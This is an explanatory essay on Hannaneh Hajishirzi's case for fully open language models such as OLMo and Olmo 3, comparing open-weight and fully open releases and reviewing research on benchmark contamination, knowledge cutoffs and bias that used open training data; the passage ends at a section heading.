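# Hannaneh Hajishirzi's case for fully open language models

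## Who Hajishirzi is and how she has made her case

Hannaneh (Hanna) Hajishirzi, a computer scientist, argues that researchers cannot scientifically study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, if they can see only the finished product. In her view, they also need public access to the text the models learned from, the code, the copies saved during training, the records of the training run and the tests.

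Hajishirzi earned her doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and has been a professor at the University of Washington since 2014, according to a December 2024 profile by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. In 2018 she joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, or AI2 in its older documents), a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. There she and Noah Smith, a University of Washington colleague, led the team behind OLMo and Tülu. OLMo, spelled Olmo from its third version, is a family of language models that Ai2 first released in February 2024. Tülu is a series of recipes, datasets and models for the later stages of training. She co-led both projects until March 2026, when the press reported her move to Microsoft. According to the biography for her 2026 Harvard talk, *OLMo 3*, the models had been downloaded more than ten million times, and she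 was helping to lead a $152 million project, supported by the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia, to build open models that handle more than text.

Much of the work that carries her name is joint. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first model, has 43 authors, and she is listed last, a place that often goes to a senior author. The press releases come from the institute. Her own words are in the abstracts of her talks, in teaching slides, and in a handful of interviews and statements to reporters.

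### How developers make a language model

Her argument depends on the files a developer has once a model is finished. OLMo 7B is a useful example because Groeneveld and colleagues describe each stage of its development. The "7B" stands for seven billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and some standard software are all anyone needs to run the model.

The work begins with collecting text. OLMo's corpus, Dolma, holds about 2.7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), though Ai2 has announced it as three trillion. Roughly four fifths comes from web pages. The rest is computer code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, out-of-copyright books and Wikipedia, which contributes only 3.7 billion tokens. Raw web text is full of junk and repetition, so the team filtered it by language, quality and content, removed duplicates, mixed the sources and cut the result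 into tokens. The choices made at each step affect what the model will know. This stage produces the corpus and the programs used to build it.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The training software then adjusts all seven billion weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and brings in the next batch. A batch for OLMo 7B held about four million tokens and the whole run covered 2.46 trillion, so training took nearly 590,000 rounds.

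A developer gets the training code, the settings (such as how large each adjustment was) and a training log, which records measurements such as the error throughout training. The developer can also find out in what order the model read its text, because the OLMo team shuffled the data identically in every run and published enough for anyone to reconstruct the exact contents of each batch. The team also trained the model on two clusters, one with AMD chips at the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and one with Nvidia chips. The test results were nearly identical after two trillion tokens, so the outcome does not seem to depend on one make of hardware.

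During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point, partly because a long job can crash. AI2 saved OLMo's every 1,000 rounds and reported more than 500 per model in its launch announcement. Researchers can use the checkpoints and the order of the training data to work out what text a model had been trained on when it could first do a given task, which they couldn't do with the final weights alone.

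A pre-trained model is good at continuing text and not much else. Post-training, the later stages, teaches it to follow instructions, converse or reason. The team used an earlier Tülu recipe with two steps for the first OLMo chat model. The model first imitates good answers to a large set of requests (instruction tuning), then learns from pairs of answers in which one is better (preference tuning). Tülu 3, released in November 2024, added a round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

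Post-training data can be as revealing as the corpus. In *Accelerating the Science of Open Language Models*, slides for a University of Washington course in spring 2025, Hajishirzi explained how her team made some of it. They used about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people to generate varied problems, including about 150,000 hard mathematics questions and 50,000 at grade-school level. GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet, both closed commercial models, then wrote step-by-step solutions. The team compared several solutions to each problem and dropped the problem if no majority agreed on an answer. Training on the roughly 60% that remained did as well on one mathematics test as training on everything, and better on another. Someone with only the final weights would not know about this filtering, or that part of an open recipe came from closed models. Developers can publish the example requests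 and answers, the preference pairs, the code and the proportions of the mix from this stage.

Evaluation happens throughout development, not just at the end. The OLMo team tested the model every 1,000 rounds and used the scores to choose its design and data. For the finished model, they reported results on eight sets of questions, mostly about common sense and elementary science. They also reported how well it predicted text from a collection spanning 585 domains, such as a single newspaper's website or one Reddit forum. Even multiple-choice tests involve decisions about scoring. The team ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them, but length alone lowers an answer's probability, so they had to choose a correction for each test. Readers can see these decisions in the evaluation code but not from the scores alone.

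Another problem is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. A model that has seen the answers will look better than it is. Groeneveld and colleagues dealt with this for their text-prediction test by removing every training document that shared paragraphs with it, which only someone with the corpus can do or verify. Axios made the same point for a general audience in its report on the launch, *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model*, explaining that access to the data lets one see whether a model has learned a skill or memorised a test.

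### Her talks and statements, 2023 to 2026

Hajishirzi was already making a case for OLMo when Ai2 announced the project in May 2023, before the model existed. She told GeekWire that it would be the first language model "specifically designed for scientific understanding and discovery". At the time, Ai2 planned a model with 70 billion weights. On 1 February 2024 it released one with seven billion and a smaller one with one billion, along with the corpus, code, checkpoints, logs and evaluation tools.

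In Ai2's release for the OLMo launch, Hajishirzi said that researchers "will finally be able to study the science of LLMs" (large language models), and she likened work without training data to drug discovery without clinical trials. She told *Fast Company* that a researcher who has only closed models is like an astronomer who knows the Solar System from newspaper pictures, a comparison that Ai2 reprinted in *Welcome, OLMo 7B!* (2024). In the launch post, *OLMo* (2024), Ai2 wrote that outsiders could now study how particular parts of the training data affect a model's later performance.

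On 18 September 2024 she gave a 15-minute talk on the main stage of the PyTorch Conference in San Francisco, for users of the popular machine-learning toolkit. In her abstract, Hajishirzi (2024) wrote that scientists "cannot study or improve" the best models because they lack access to the weights, data, code and even the documentation. Nicoud, an IBM staff writer, interviewed her afterwards and asked about trust. In *Trustworthy AI*, she told him that her team had begun with doubts about the test scores some companies reported, and that other researchers were already using OLMo's checkpoints to observe how knowledge develops during training. She said open-source AI was essential "to enable and accelerate the science of language models".

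Hajishirzi's clearest first-person statement of the thesis is the abstract of *OLMo*, her talk at Columbia University on 23 October 2024. It repeats the opening of the OLMo paper almost word for word, but presents the joint position as her own by changing the 43 authors' "we believe" to "I argue". She argues that it is essential for the research community to have powerful, truly open models because the undisclosed details matter so much for studying a model's biases and risks.

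By December Hajishirzi's wording had begun to change. In *How to build fully open language models*, at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, she started from the same two sentences about commercial secrecy. But she replaced the sentence containing "I argue" with a remark that training is expensive and a promise to show how better data, designs and methods produce stronger models with less computing power. The change alone proves little, because the workshop was about efficiency and this was the obvious topic to discuss there.

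Her slides from spring 2025 have both themes. The lecture is titled "Accelerating the Science of Open Language Models", and a later heading is about an open ecosystem "to Accelerate Innovation". In August 2025 OpenAI released models whose weights anyone could download. She responded with a statement, reported by GeekWire, that asked for much more than weights and listed "global competitiveness" among the things at stake.

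She then gave a keynote titled "Open-Science AI" on 7 November 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The abstract starts with "Innovation and competitiveness in AI", and the stated aim is to build open models that can compete with proprietary ones. Most of the abstract is about her team's inventions. They include FlexOLMo, which trains a model in modules so that owners of private data can contribute without handing it over, and OLMoTrace, which traces a model's output back to passages in its training text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is also included, described as a method that has opened up a field of research. Attendees from a company research lab recalled in Megagon Labs' *EMNLP 2025 Highlights and Research Directions* that she said competing with proprietary models takes efficient, scientifically grounded methods as well as computing power, and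 that open releases had led others to build on the work and publish.

On 30 January 2026, Hajishirzi presented Olmo 3 at Harvard's Kempner Institute, along with the idea of a "model flow", Ai2's name for the whole life cycle of a model: every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency that went into it. She promised "infinite customization through intervention at any stage", not only at the final weights. On this view, a hospital or a company could return to a checkpoint from the middle of training, add its own text and rerun the later stages. She also reported that the 32-billion-weight version that reasons step by step had narrowed the gap to the best models of similar size that publish only their weights, such as Qwen 3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on a sixth as many tokens.

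In 2024, the people Hajishirzi said needed the data were mostly scientists trying to understand a model. By early 2026 they were at least as much developers who wanted to change one, and she had moved the rivals from the background of her argument to its first line. Her audiences do not explain the shift, since EMNLP and the Kempner Institute are research venues where an appeal to pure science would have gone down well. Still, only her emphasis changed. She was already using the phrase "study or improve" in September 2024, and three months later Smith told GeekWire how she had rallied the Tülu 3 team around beating a competitor's model, which he would call only "X", without giving up scientific integrity. Her later talks still present openness as a way of doing science.

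The two emphases require different evidence. If openness is for understanding, the test is whether researchers have learned something from the data and checkpoints that they could not have learned from the weights, and a model some way behind the best can still serve. The claim that open models can compete depends on test scores against rivals that release new models every few months. Her wording joins the two, though, because even at Columbia the models she called essential had to be "powerful" as well as open. A model's strength also matters for understanding, since what a researcher finds in a weak model may not hold for the strong ones people use.

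## What "fully open" means and how it differs from "open-weight"

A language model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights but its training data, and usually much of its training process, remain undisclosed. It is fully open if the developer also publishes the training data, code, checkpoints, logs and evaluations. Many releases fall somewhere between the two. When Groeneveld and colleagues introduced OLMo in 2024, they described how much of each earlier model was public. Mistral had published the weights of Mixtral 8x7B with a brief report. Meta's LLaMA came with detailed instructions for adapting it. MosaicML had described the mixture of text used to train its MPT models without releasing the text, and Falcon's developers had released part of theirs. The most open were Pythia and BLOOM, which came with training code, checkpoints and data. The OLMo team also credited the LLM360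 group with aims similar to its own.

In an August 2025 statement for Ai2, Hajishirzi welcomed OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b but said it did not settle what counts as "meaningful openness in AI", GeekWire reported. Besides open weights, she asked for open data, "transparent training methods", checkpoints from pre-training and mid-training, and shared evaluations. (Mid-training is a shorter stage that follows pre-training and uses a smaller, better selection of text.) She asked for a little less than her team publishes. She didn't mention logs, and a good description might count as a transparent method even without the code. Ai2 kept the distinction after she left. In July 2026 it credited open-weight models with letting people use and adapt AI, and said its own releases add the data, code, methods, checkpoints, evaluations and documentation (Ai2, 2026).

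OpenAI released more than the weights of its gpt-oss models. It described their design, including the number of layers and of "experts", the modules that divide up a model's work. Users can read the whole chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI said it had avoided training that reasoning directly, so that researchers could monitor it for signs of deception. It also promised to publish a set of test cases from a $500,000 contest to find safety problems. But it did not release the training data, saying only that the text focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, and it gave few details of its training methods. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, called this "minimal disclosure" beyond the weights and their licence. Experts made a similar complaint to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's own *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b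 Model Card* (2025) calls the models "open-weight".

The table compares three models from 2025.

| What the developer published | Closed: GPT-5 | Open-weight: gpt-oss-120b | Fully open: Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the model | Little or nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-training and post-training data | No | No | Yes |
| Training code | No | No | Yes |
| Checkpoints and training logs | No | No | Yes |
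| Evaluations | Scores | Scores, and a promised safety data set | Scores and the code that produced them |

Some open-weight releases leave out some of the weights too. Hajishirzi and her co-authors note in the Olmo 3 paper that Alibaba released the post-trained version of Qwen 3 32B but not the base model.

### What AI2 released with OLMo and Olmo 3

In February 2024, AI2 released four versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, which differed in design, training settings and hardware. Each of these, as well as the one-billion-parameter model, was trained on at least two trillion tokens. Besides the corpus, checkpoints and logs, AI2 published the programs that built the corpus, tools for searching it, the chat versions of the model and the data used to train them. The code and weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. However, Groeneveld and colleagues said they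 had not provided extensive logs of unsuccessful training runs, so outsiders could retrace the successful run but learn little about the failures.

The next generation had models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights and thousands of checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on these models, describes Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 as "open-weight only".

Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights. Each size has a base model, a Think version that reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version that answers directly. The larger Instruct model came slightly later, as Olmo 3.1. Another 7B version, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model so that researchers can study how pre-training data affects that stage. The smaller base model was pre-trained on 5.93 trillion tokens and the larger one on 5.5 trillion. Mid-training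 used a mix of 100 billion tokens, and a final stage on long documents added 50 billion for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger.

For each of these stages, Ai2 released both the exact text the models were trained on and the larger pool it was chosen from. The pools hold about nine trillion tokens for pre-training, two trillion for mid-training and 640 billion for the long documents. Outsiders can therefore examine much of what the team left out, or try a different selection. Ai2 also released samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for researchers with less computing power. The release includes the post-training data for every version, the code for each stage, the logs, and a program that searches training text for test questions. In its scoring guide, Artificial Analysis classes the weights as free of meaningful restrictions and the data as open to commercial use with attribution.

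### Borrowed weights, borrowed text and private data

Not everything Hajishirzi has presented as open fits this definition. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 released in January 2025, has 405 billion weights and public post-training data. She called it "our largest-scale, fully open-source post-trained model to date" in VentureBeat's *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model that bests DeepSeek v3*. "We don't leverage any closed datasets," she said in the same coverage, according to *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model*, a thread on the forum of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software.

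But Tülu 3 405B began as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* entry, nothing is known about the text on which Meta pre-trained that model, and Tülu carries Meta's own licence, which the OSI has not approved. Hajishirzi's sentence about datasets can be true only of the data her team added. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) more exactly announced "fully open post-training recipes" applied to "the largest open-weight models". The team started from someone else's weights because, as GeekWire explained when the first Tülu 3 models came out, it wanted to help people make good post-trained models without the computing power that pre-training takes. Tülu 3 405B is an open-weight model with an open post-training stage. To get a fully open model from such a recipe, a developer has to start from a base like OLMo.

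An open dataset can also contain text written by closed models, such as the mathematics solutions in Hajishirzi's 2025 slides. Groeneveld and colleagues had hoped in 2024 to rely less on other models' output, but by Olmo 3 its use had spread from post-training to mid-training. Hajishirzi and her co-authors label more than half of the 100 billion mid-training tokens as synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote reasoning for mathematics and programming problems, and other text came from Google's Gemini and the open-weight Qwen models. The synthetic text is a small amount compared with the nearly six trillion tokens of pre-training, but the team chose it to improve particular skills.

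The team found that SwallowMath, a collection of mathematical web pages rewritten by a Llama model, worked well but carried restrictions from Llama's licence. It therefore made its own version with Qwen 3, which has a more permissive licence, and did the same for another mathematics collection and one of computer code. In short trials, the SwallowMath replacement did at least as well as the original. The code replacement was less effective. Five billion tokens of it raised the score on a programming test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original.

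These datasets still count as open, since anyone can read every token and train on it. But outsiders cannot find out what data GPT-4.1 was trained on before it generated its share. If it had memorised test questions, altered versions could have ended up in Olmo's training data, and a search for matching strings of words might miss them. "Fully open" describes what a developer publishes, and a model can meet that standard even if some of its skill comes from closed models.

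FlexOlmo is harder to fit into the definition of "fully open" because it is designed to use data that nobody will publish. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), which Hajishirzi co-authored, is aimed at organisations such as hospitals and banks, which often cannot legally share their records. Each data owner receives the same public model and copies its feedforward layers, which process each token separately. The owner trains only this copy, called an expert, and keeps the original layers and the rest of the model fixed. Because every expert is trained alongside the same fixed original, the experts work together when combined, even without joint training.

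The combined model needs a router to decide which experts handle a token. The router holds a list of numbers for each expert. This list starts as an average over a sample of the data owner's documents, and the owner then adjusts it in private. The router compares each list with the model's internal representation of the token, picks the experts that match best and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to better matches. Deleting an expert and its list removes the influence of that owner's data without retraining.

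The combined model did 41% better on average than the public model alone across 31 tasks. But the seven "closed" datasets in the experiments were mostly stand-ins for private data, including news and creative writing from a public web crawl, open-access papers and Reddit posts that Ai2 had once released.

If a hospital contributed an expert, outsiders could study the method, the public data and the combined weights. They could also switch off the hospital's expert to see what the model lost. They could not read the hospital's records or check them for test questions, so the model would not be fully open and would not meet the demand for open data in Hajishirzi's statement. When she included FlexOlmo in a keynote called "Open-Science AI", she used "open" more broadly, to describe published research that can include private data.

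### The Open Source Initiative's weaker rule

Private records were also one reason the OSI did not require open data in its definition of open source AI, published in October 2024. As InfoQ (2024) summarised it, the definition requires information about the data, complete code, and the model's parameters (its weights), including intermediate training states. The code has to cover filtering, training settings and testing, so on most points the OSI asks for much the same as Hajishirzi. Developers don't have to release the data itself, but they must describe it in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", as BigDATAwire (2024) reported.

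The definition doesn't require developers to release their data, mainly for legal reasons. According to an article published by All Things Open, exceptions in European Union copyright law let developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them. If the definition required the data, open source developers would have to break the law or use smaller datasets, and none could use medical records. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 with Hajishirzi, gave the same explanation in Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, where he argued that a workable definition can't require people to do something potentially illegal.

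The OSI also thought openness about data could put honest developers at a disadvantage. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* used OLMo's corpus, Dolma, as one example. The OSI argued that closed companies may well have trained on the same questionable material, but that this is much harder to prove when they keep their data secret. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* added, in its answers to common questions, that a strict rule would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche. A participant in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* doubted that the data would get much use, saying that nobody retrains OLMo or Pythia from scratch to check a copy before passing it on, the way the Debian project rebuilds ordinary software.

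Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition, called the OSI's AI definition "less than Open Source" in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), and said the old definition could apply to training data as well as to software. Open source is supposed to give people the freedom to use, study, modify and share a program. A forum post, *The Missing Third Leg*, objected that without the data people can use and share a model but cannot fully study or modify it. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, the database entrepreneur Peter Zaitsev criticised the exemption for "unshareable" data, which a developer only has to describe.

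The legal argument is a good reason not to require everyone who calls a model "open source" to release its training data, but it doesn't show that a description is as useful as the data. A description may be enough to build a similar system, but Hajishirzi wants researchers to be able to study the existing one. To check for contamination, for example, they need the training text itself, though they don't need to retrain the model.

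The two standards can coexist. The OSI says its baseline does not stop others from demanding more, and its page *What's Open Source AI?* lists Ai2 among the organisations endorsing the definition. OLMo passed the OSI's trial assessment, along with Pythia, Google's T5, and LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder. The OSI is stricter about licences. BLOOM, which Groeneveld and colleagues counted among the most open models, would probably pass only if its licence terms changed. Tülu 3 405B would fail because of its Llama licence and the lack of information about its pre-training data, although the person who started the forum thread thought it seemed to qualify.

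### Who else meets the stricter standard

Hajishirzi and her co-authors list four other model families as fully open: Marin from Stanford, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, K2-V2 from LLM360, and Gaperon. These models have between 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The developer and blogger Simon Willison had not heard of Marin or Apertus before Olmo 3 came out. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), he accepted Ai2's claim to have the best fully open reasoning model of its size, provided that "fully open" includes the training data. The definition therefore determines which models Olmo is compared with.

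Two indexes now rank models by openness. One, from Artificial Analysis, gives up to 18 points, six each for the weights, the data, and the methods and code, and converts the total to a score out of 100. In early December 2026, 14 models were tied for first place at 89, including versions of Olmo 3, OLMo 2, Apertus and K2-V2. All of them lose two of the 18 points because their data licences require attribution. OpenAI's closed o3 scores 6 out of 100.

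Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 83, up from 67 for an earlier Nemotron model a year before. It is one point out of 18 behind the leaders because Nvidia shares only part of the training data. By Hajishirzi's definition, a model with that gap is not fully open, but in the index the gap lowers the score no more than a small difference in licensing would.

The European Open Source AI Index uses 14 criteria, including documentation and ease of access. In August 2026 it ranked YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ (a version of BLOOM), Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM. K2 was 13th, Tülu 33rd and OpenAI's gpt-oss 61st, while Marin was not on the list. Neither index has a separate criterion for checkpoints from the middle of training or for training logs, so a model could come first in both without publishing everything that OLMo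 does.

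## Why she says science needs more than the weights

Hajishirzi has made her scientific case in short statements, never as a step-by-step argument. Taken together with the paper that introduced OLMo, they rest on four premises:

1. To explain why a model behaves as it does, researchers must be able to examine what caused the behaviour.
2. The causes lie largely in the training data and the training process.
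3. The weights do not reveal those causes.
4. Each of the other things a developer can release answers questions that the rest cannot.

In February 2024, VentureBeat reported Hajishirzi as saying that without the training data, researchers "cannot scientifically understand how a model is working". Later that year, she told Nicoud that a company might explain its model's behavior by saying that it responds in a certain way because of certain patterns in its training data.

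The fourth premise is why she asks for so many files. With the data, researchers can find out where a model's knowledge came from and whether the training text included the test questions. Checkpoints let them see when an ability appeared. With the training code, they can retrain a model with one thing changed. Logs record failures during training, such as the sudden jumps in error that Groeneveld and colleagues chose OLMo's settings to avoid. To compare two models' scores, researchers also need the evaluation code to check that both were tested under the same rules.

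### The comparison with drug trials

Hajishirzi's comparison with "drug discovery without clinical trials" works well for the data and code together. In a trial, some patients get the drug and others don't, so doctors can attribute a difference between the groups to the drug. A developer with the data and code can test the effect of text in the same way, by training two models that differ in one ingredient.

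The comparison to a clinical trial works less well for the training data alone. A trial tests a finished product, and a drug can pass without anyone knowing how it works. The equivalent for a language model is to test its answers, which anyone with the weights can do, and often anyone with a paid account. The training data is more like a list of ingredients. Most researchers who use it count how often something appears in the text and check whether the model's behaviour varies with the count, which is closer to epidemiology than to a trial.

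In the same statement, she mentioned studying the Solar System without a telescope. The analogy fits work with a closed model, but it fits less well when researchers have the weights, because they can look inside the model and change what happens there, while astronomers can't alter a planet.

### Test questions in the training data

Her argument is strongest on contamination. In an invented example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and its developer reports a score of 80%. A researcher then searches the training data and finds paraphrases of 300 of the questions. The model got 285 of those right (95%), but only 515 of the other 700 (73.6%). Nobody could calculate the 73.6% from the weights or the published score, because identifying the paraphrased questions requires the training data.

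Hajishirzi told Nicoud that her team had "questioned the validity of numbers reported by some companies". She worried specifically that companies had picked the tests, or parts of tests, on which they did well. That is a different problem from contamination, and the remedy is to publish the evaluation code and the full results. But she also said that her team gives access to its data, so that outsiders can see what is in it.

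In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data this way. The team, from Arb Research, Charles University and Oxford, counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, whatever the wording. They took all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the text used earlier in training, about 260 gigabytes altogether, and used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each test question, they found the passages with the most similar numbers and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether they were duplicates, checking up to 100 from each of five datasets.

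Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The Olmo team had filtered its data for test questions, but when Spiesberger and colleagues ran that filter on the duplicates they had found, it removed only 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

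To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split a reasoning test called MuSR into two halves of 125 questions each and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. They had found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half they had not rewritten. On a similar test made of detective stories, accuracy stayed at about 28%. This suggests that the model had learned how to do MuSR and little else, but the detective stories were a poor check because the model was close to guessing on them from the start.

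The team then trained a model on 10,000 examples that included four paraphrases of each question, an amount closer to their estimate for Olmo's real data. On the untouched half, this model scored 11.4 points higher than one trained without paraphrases, partly because the model trained without them got worse during training. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models showed gaps of 9.9 and 11.4 points.

These results complicate the invented example. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so the 300 paraphrased questions may also have been easier, and the model might have done well on them anyway. If so, 73.6% is too low. But if paraphrases of some questions raise the score on the rest, 73.6% is too high. Part of the gain may even be real, since training on duplicates of MBPP also raised Olmo's score on a different programming test from 55% to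 67%. To find out, someone would have to remove the paraphrases and retrain the model, which takes the code as well as the data.

Spiesberger and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated. Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data, and blaming Olmo for contamination found because its data is open would discourage others from being open.

### Did these studies need a fully open model?

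In July 2026, four months after the reports of Hajishirzi's move to Microsoft, Ai2 listed four studies that had used its models, including the one on paraphrases. "In all of these cases, a fully open model was essential," it wrote. That goes further than anything Hajishirzi herself has said about particular studies.

The search for paraphrases was impossible without the training data. The training experiments didn't depend on it, since the team repeated them on Qwen models, whose data is secret. Ai2 also says the study used intermediate checkpoints, but the main experiments started from the released base and Instruct models.

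The second study is about knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which developers say their training data ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well eight models, including OLMo, predicted each version. They called the month whose versions a model predicted best its "effective cutoff". RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, best predicted the versions from mid-2019. OLMo's effective cutoff was later than RedPajama's, but it too leaned towards older versions.

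Anyone with the weights can take this measurement. To explain the result, the team had to search nearly four trillion tokens of training data from several models. They found that recent copies of the web contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles, and that developers' programs for removing duplicates miss many of them. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

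The team could also compare two versions of Pythia in something close to a controlled experiment. Pythia's developers had trained one version on a corpus that deliberately included Wikipedia three times, and another after removing duplicates. The first version had a sharp effective cutoff that matched the date of that Wikipedia copy, while the second version's cutoff was earlier and less clear. The comparison isn't perfect, since removing duplicates also changed other parts of the corpus, but it supports the explanation the team had reached by searching.

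Open training data was essential to the explanation in *Dated Data*, but much of that data belonged to models other than OLMo. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs*, Marone said the team had tried the same methods on closed models but "can't verify our findings like we could for Olmo".

The third study tested whether models know about individual drugs or guess from their names. Drug names follow a system in which, for example, "-cillin" marks a type of antibiotic. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, took 653 real drugs and replaced the beginning of each name, the ending, or both with invented syllables. They then measured the probability that a model gave to the correct definition. The share of its apparent knowledge that came from the ending alone is

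(*p*(real ending only) − *p*(all invented)) / (*p*(real name) − *p*(all invented)).

Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for the made-up "dimicillin" and 0.3 for a wholly invented word. The real name raises the probability by 0.6 over the wholly invented word, and the ending "-cillin" alone raises it by 0.4, so the ending accounts for two thirds of the increase. The researchers averaged the result over ten invented variants of each name.

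For 59% of the drugs, the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model did not reliably do better with the real name than with a wholly invented one. For another 18%, it relied mainly on the name's ending. When the question was whether a drug treats a particular condition, the figures were 51% and 12%.

The team needed only the weights to repeat these measurements on Qwen 2.5 and a medical version of it, and to trace the effect inside Qwen. They needed Olmo to find out where the habit came from. They used infini-gram, Ai2's tool for finding exact phrases in huge collections of text, to count how often each drug appeared in the training data. They also examined checkpoints and found that the model learned to use endings early in training and learned about whole names later.

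In Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), Mo and colleagues report that in the definition test, the model relied more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rarer in the data, though the correlation was weak (−0.21). They found no significant link between rarity and reliance on the ending in the treatment test.

Two studies that Ai2 left off its July list fit the premises at least as well. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025) describes how Yuan He's team at Oxford gave models pairs of sentences such as "A is B's sibling" and "B is A's sibling". The models were more likely to accept the version that started with the more common name, and the team could count how often each name appeared in Dolma. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examined which year a model treats as the present, judging by the verb tense it uses after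 a phrase such as "In 2023 there". The researchers compared the answer with the tenses in the training text, and followed a small OLMo 2 model through its checkpoints. After instruction tuning, the model treated 2023, the year its training data ended, as the present.

### What researchers can learn from weights alone

The remaining study on Ai2's list did not need a fully open model. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 7B Instruct to write 1,000 short descriptions of patients for each of several diseases. Women made up 98% of the patients it described with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, compared with about 64% in American studies. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94% and 76%.

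The team then looked for where the model represents a patient's gender. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. They copied the activations for "Male" into one of the middle layers as the model processed the name of the disease. When they at least doubled the strength of the copied activations, every patient in the new descriptions was a man.

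They used a similar method on 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, after removing words that gave away the patient's gender. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when they inserted the signal for "female" than when they inserted the one for "male". The gap between Black and white patients was 8.25 points. Both gaps varied with the wording of the question.

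Ai2 wrote in *Clinical NLP using Olmo* (2025) that this kind of clinical research is practical only with "a truly open model". But Byron Wallace, one of the researchers, said in the same article that they needed an open model to get at its "weights and activations", which any open-weight model provides. The team used one, Meta's Llama 3.1, to check that their changes had not spoiled the text. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of how stereotypes affect the way models treat their users, also ran OLMo 2 alongside Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, and described all three as "open-weight".

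Ahsan and colleagues changed something inside the model and saw its answers change, which is a causal explanation by any ordinary standard, so Hajishirzi's sentence about scientific understanding is too strong. Her premise that the causes lie in the data and training is about how the model came to be that way, which is a different kind of cause. The clinical study can locate the signal that makes the model describe a patient as female, but it can't show whether OLMo exaggerates the imbalance between men and women because its training text does, or because training amplified a smaller imbalance. Counting the men and women in Dolma's passages about sarcoidosis would be a good first step.

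The weights provide some evidence even on questions of origin. Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs without looking at the data, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) needed only a model's answers. Its developers estimated that the training data for Grok 4, a closed model, ended around late 2024, because the model's answers about later events got worse and it refused to answer more often. These are still inferences, and Cheng and colleagues kept their results on closed models out of their main text because they could not check them. So the premise that weights do not reveal the causes needs softening. Researchers can get clues from a model alone, but they need open data to learn how far to trust those clues.

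### Who can afford to train a model again

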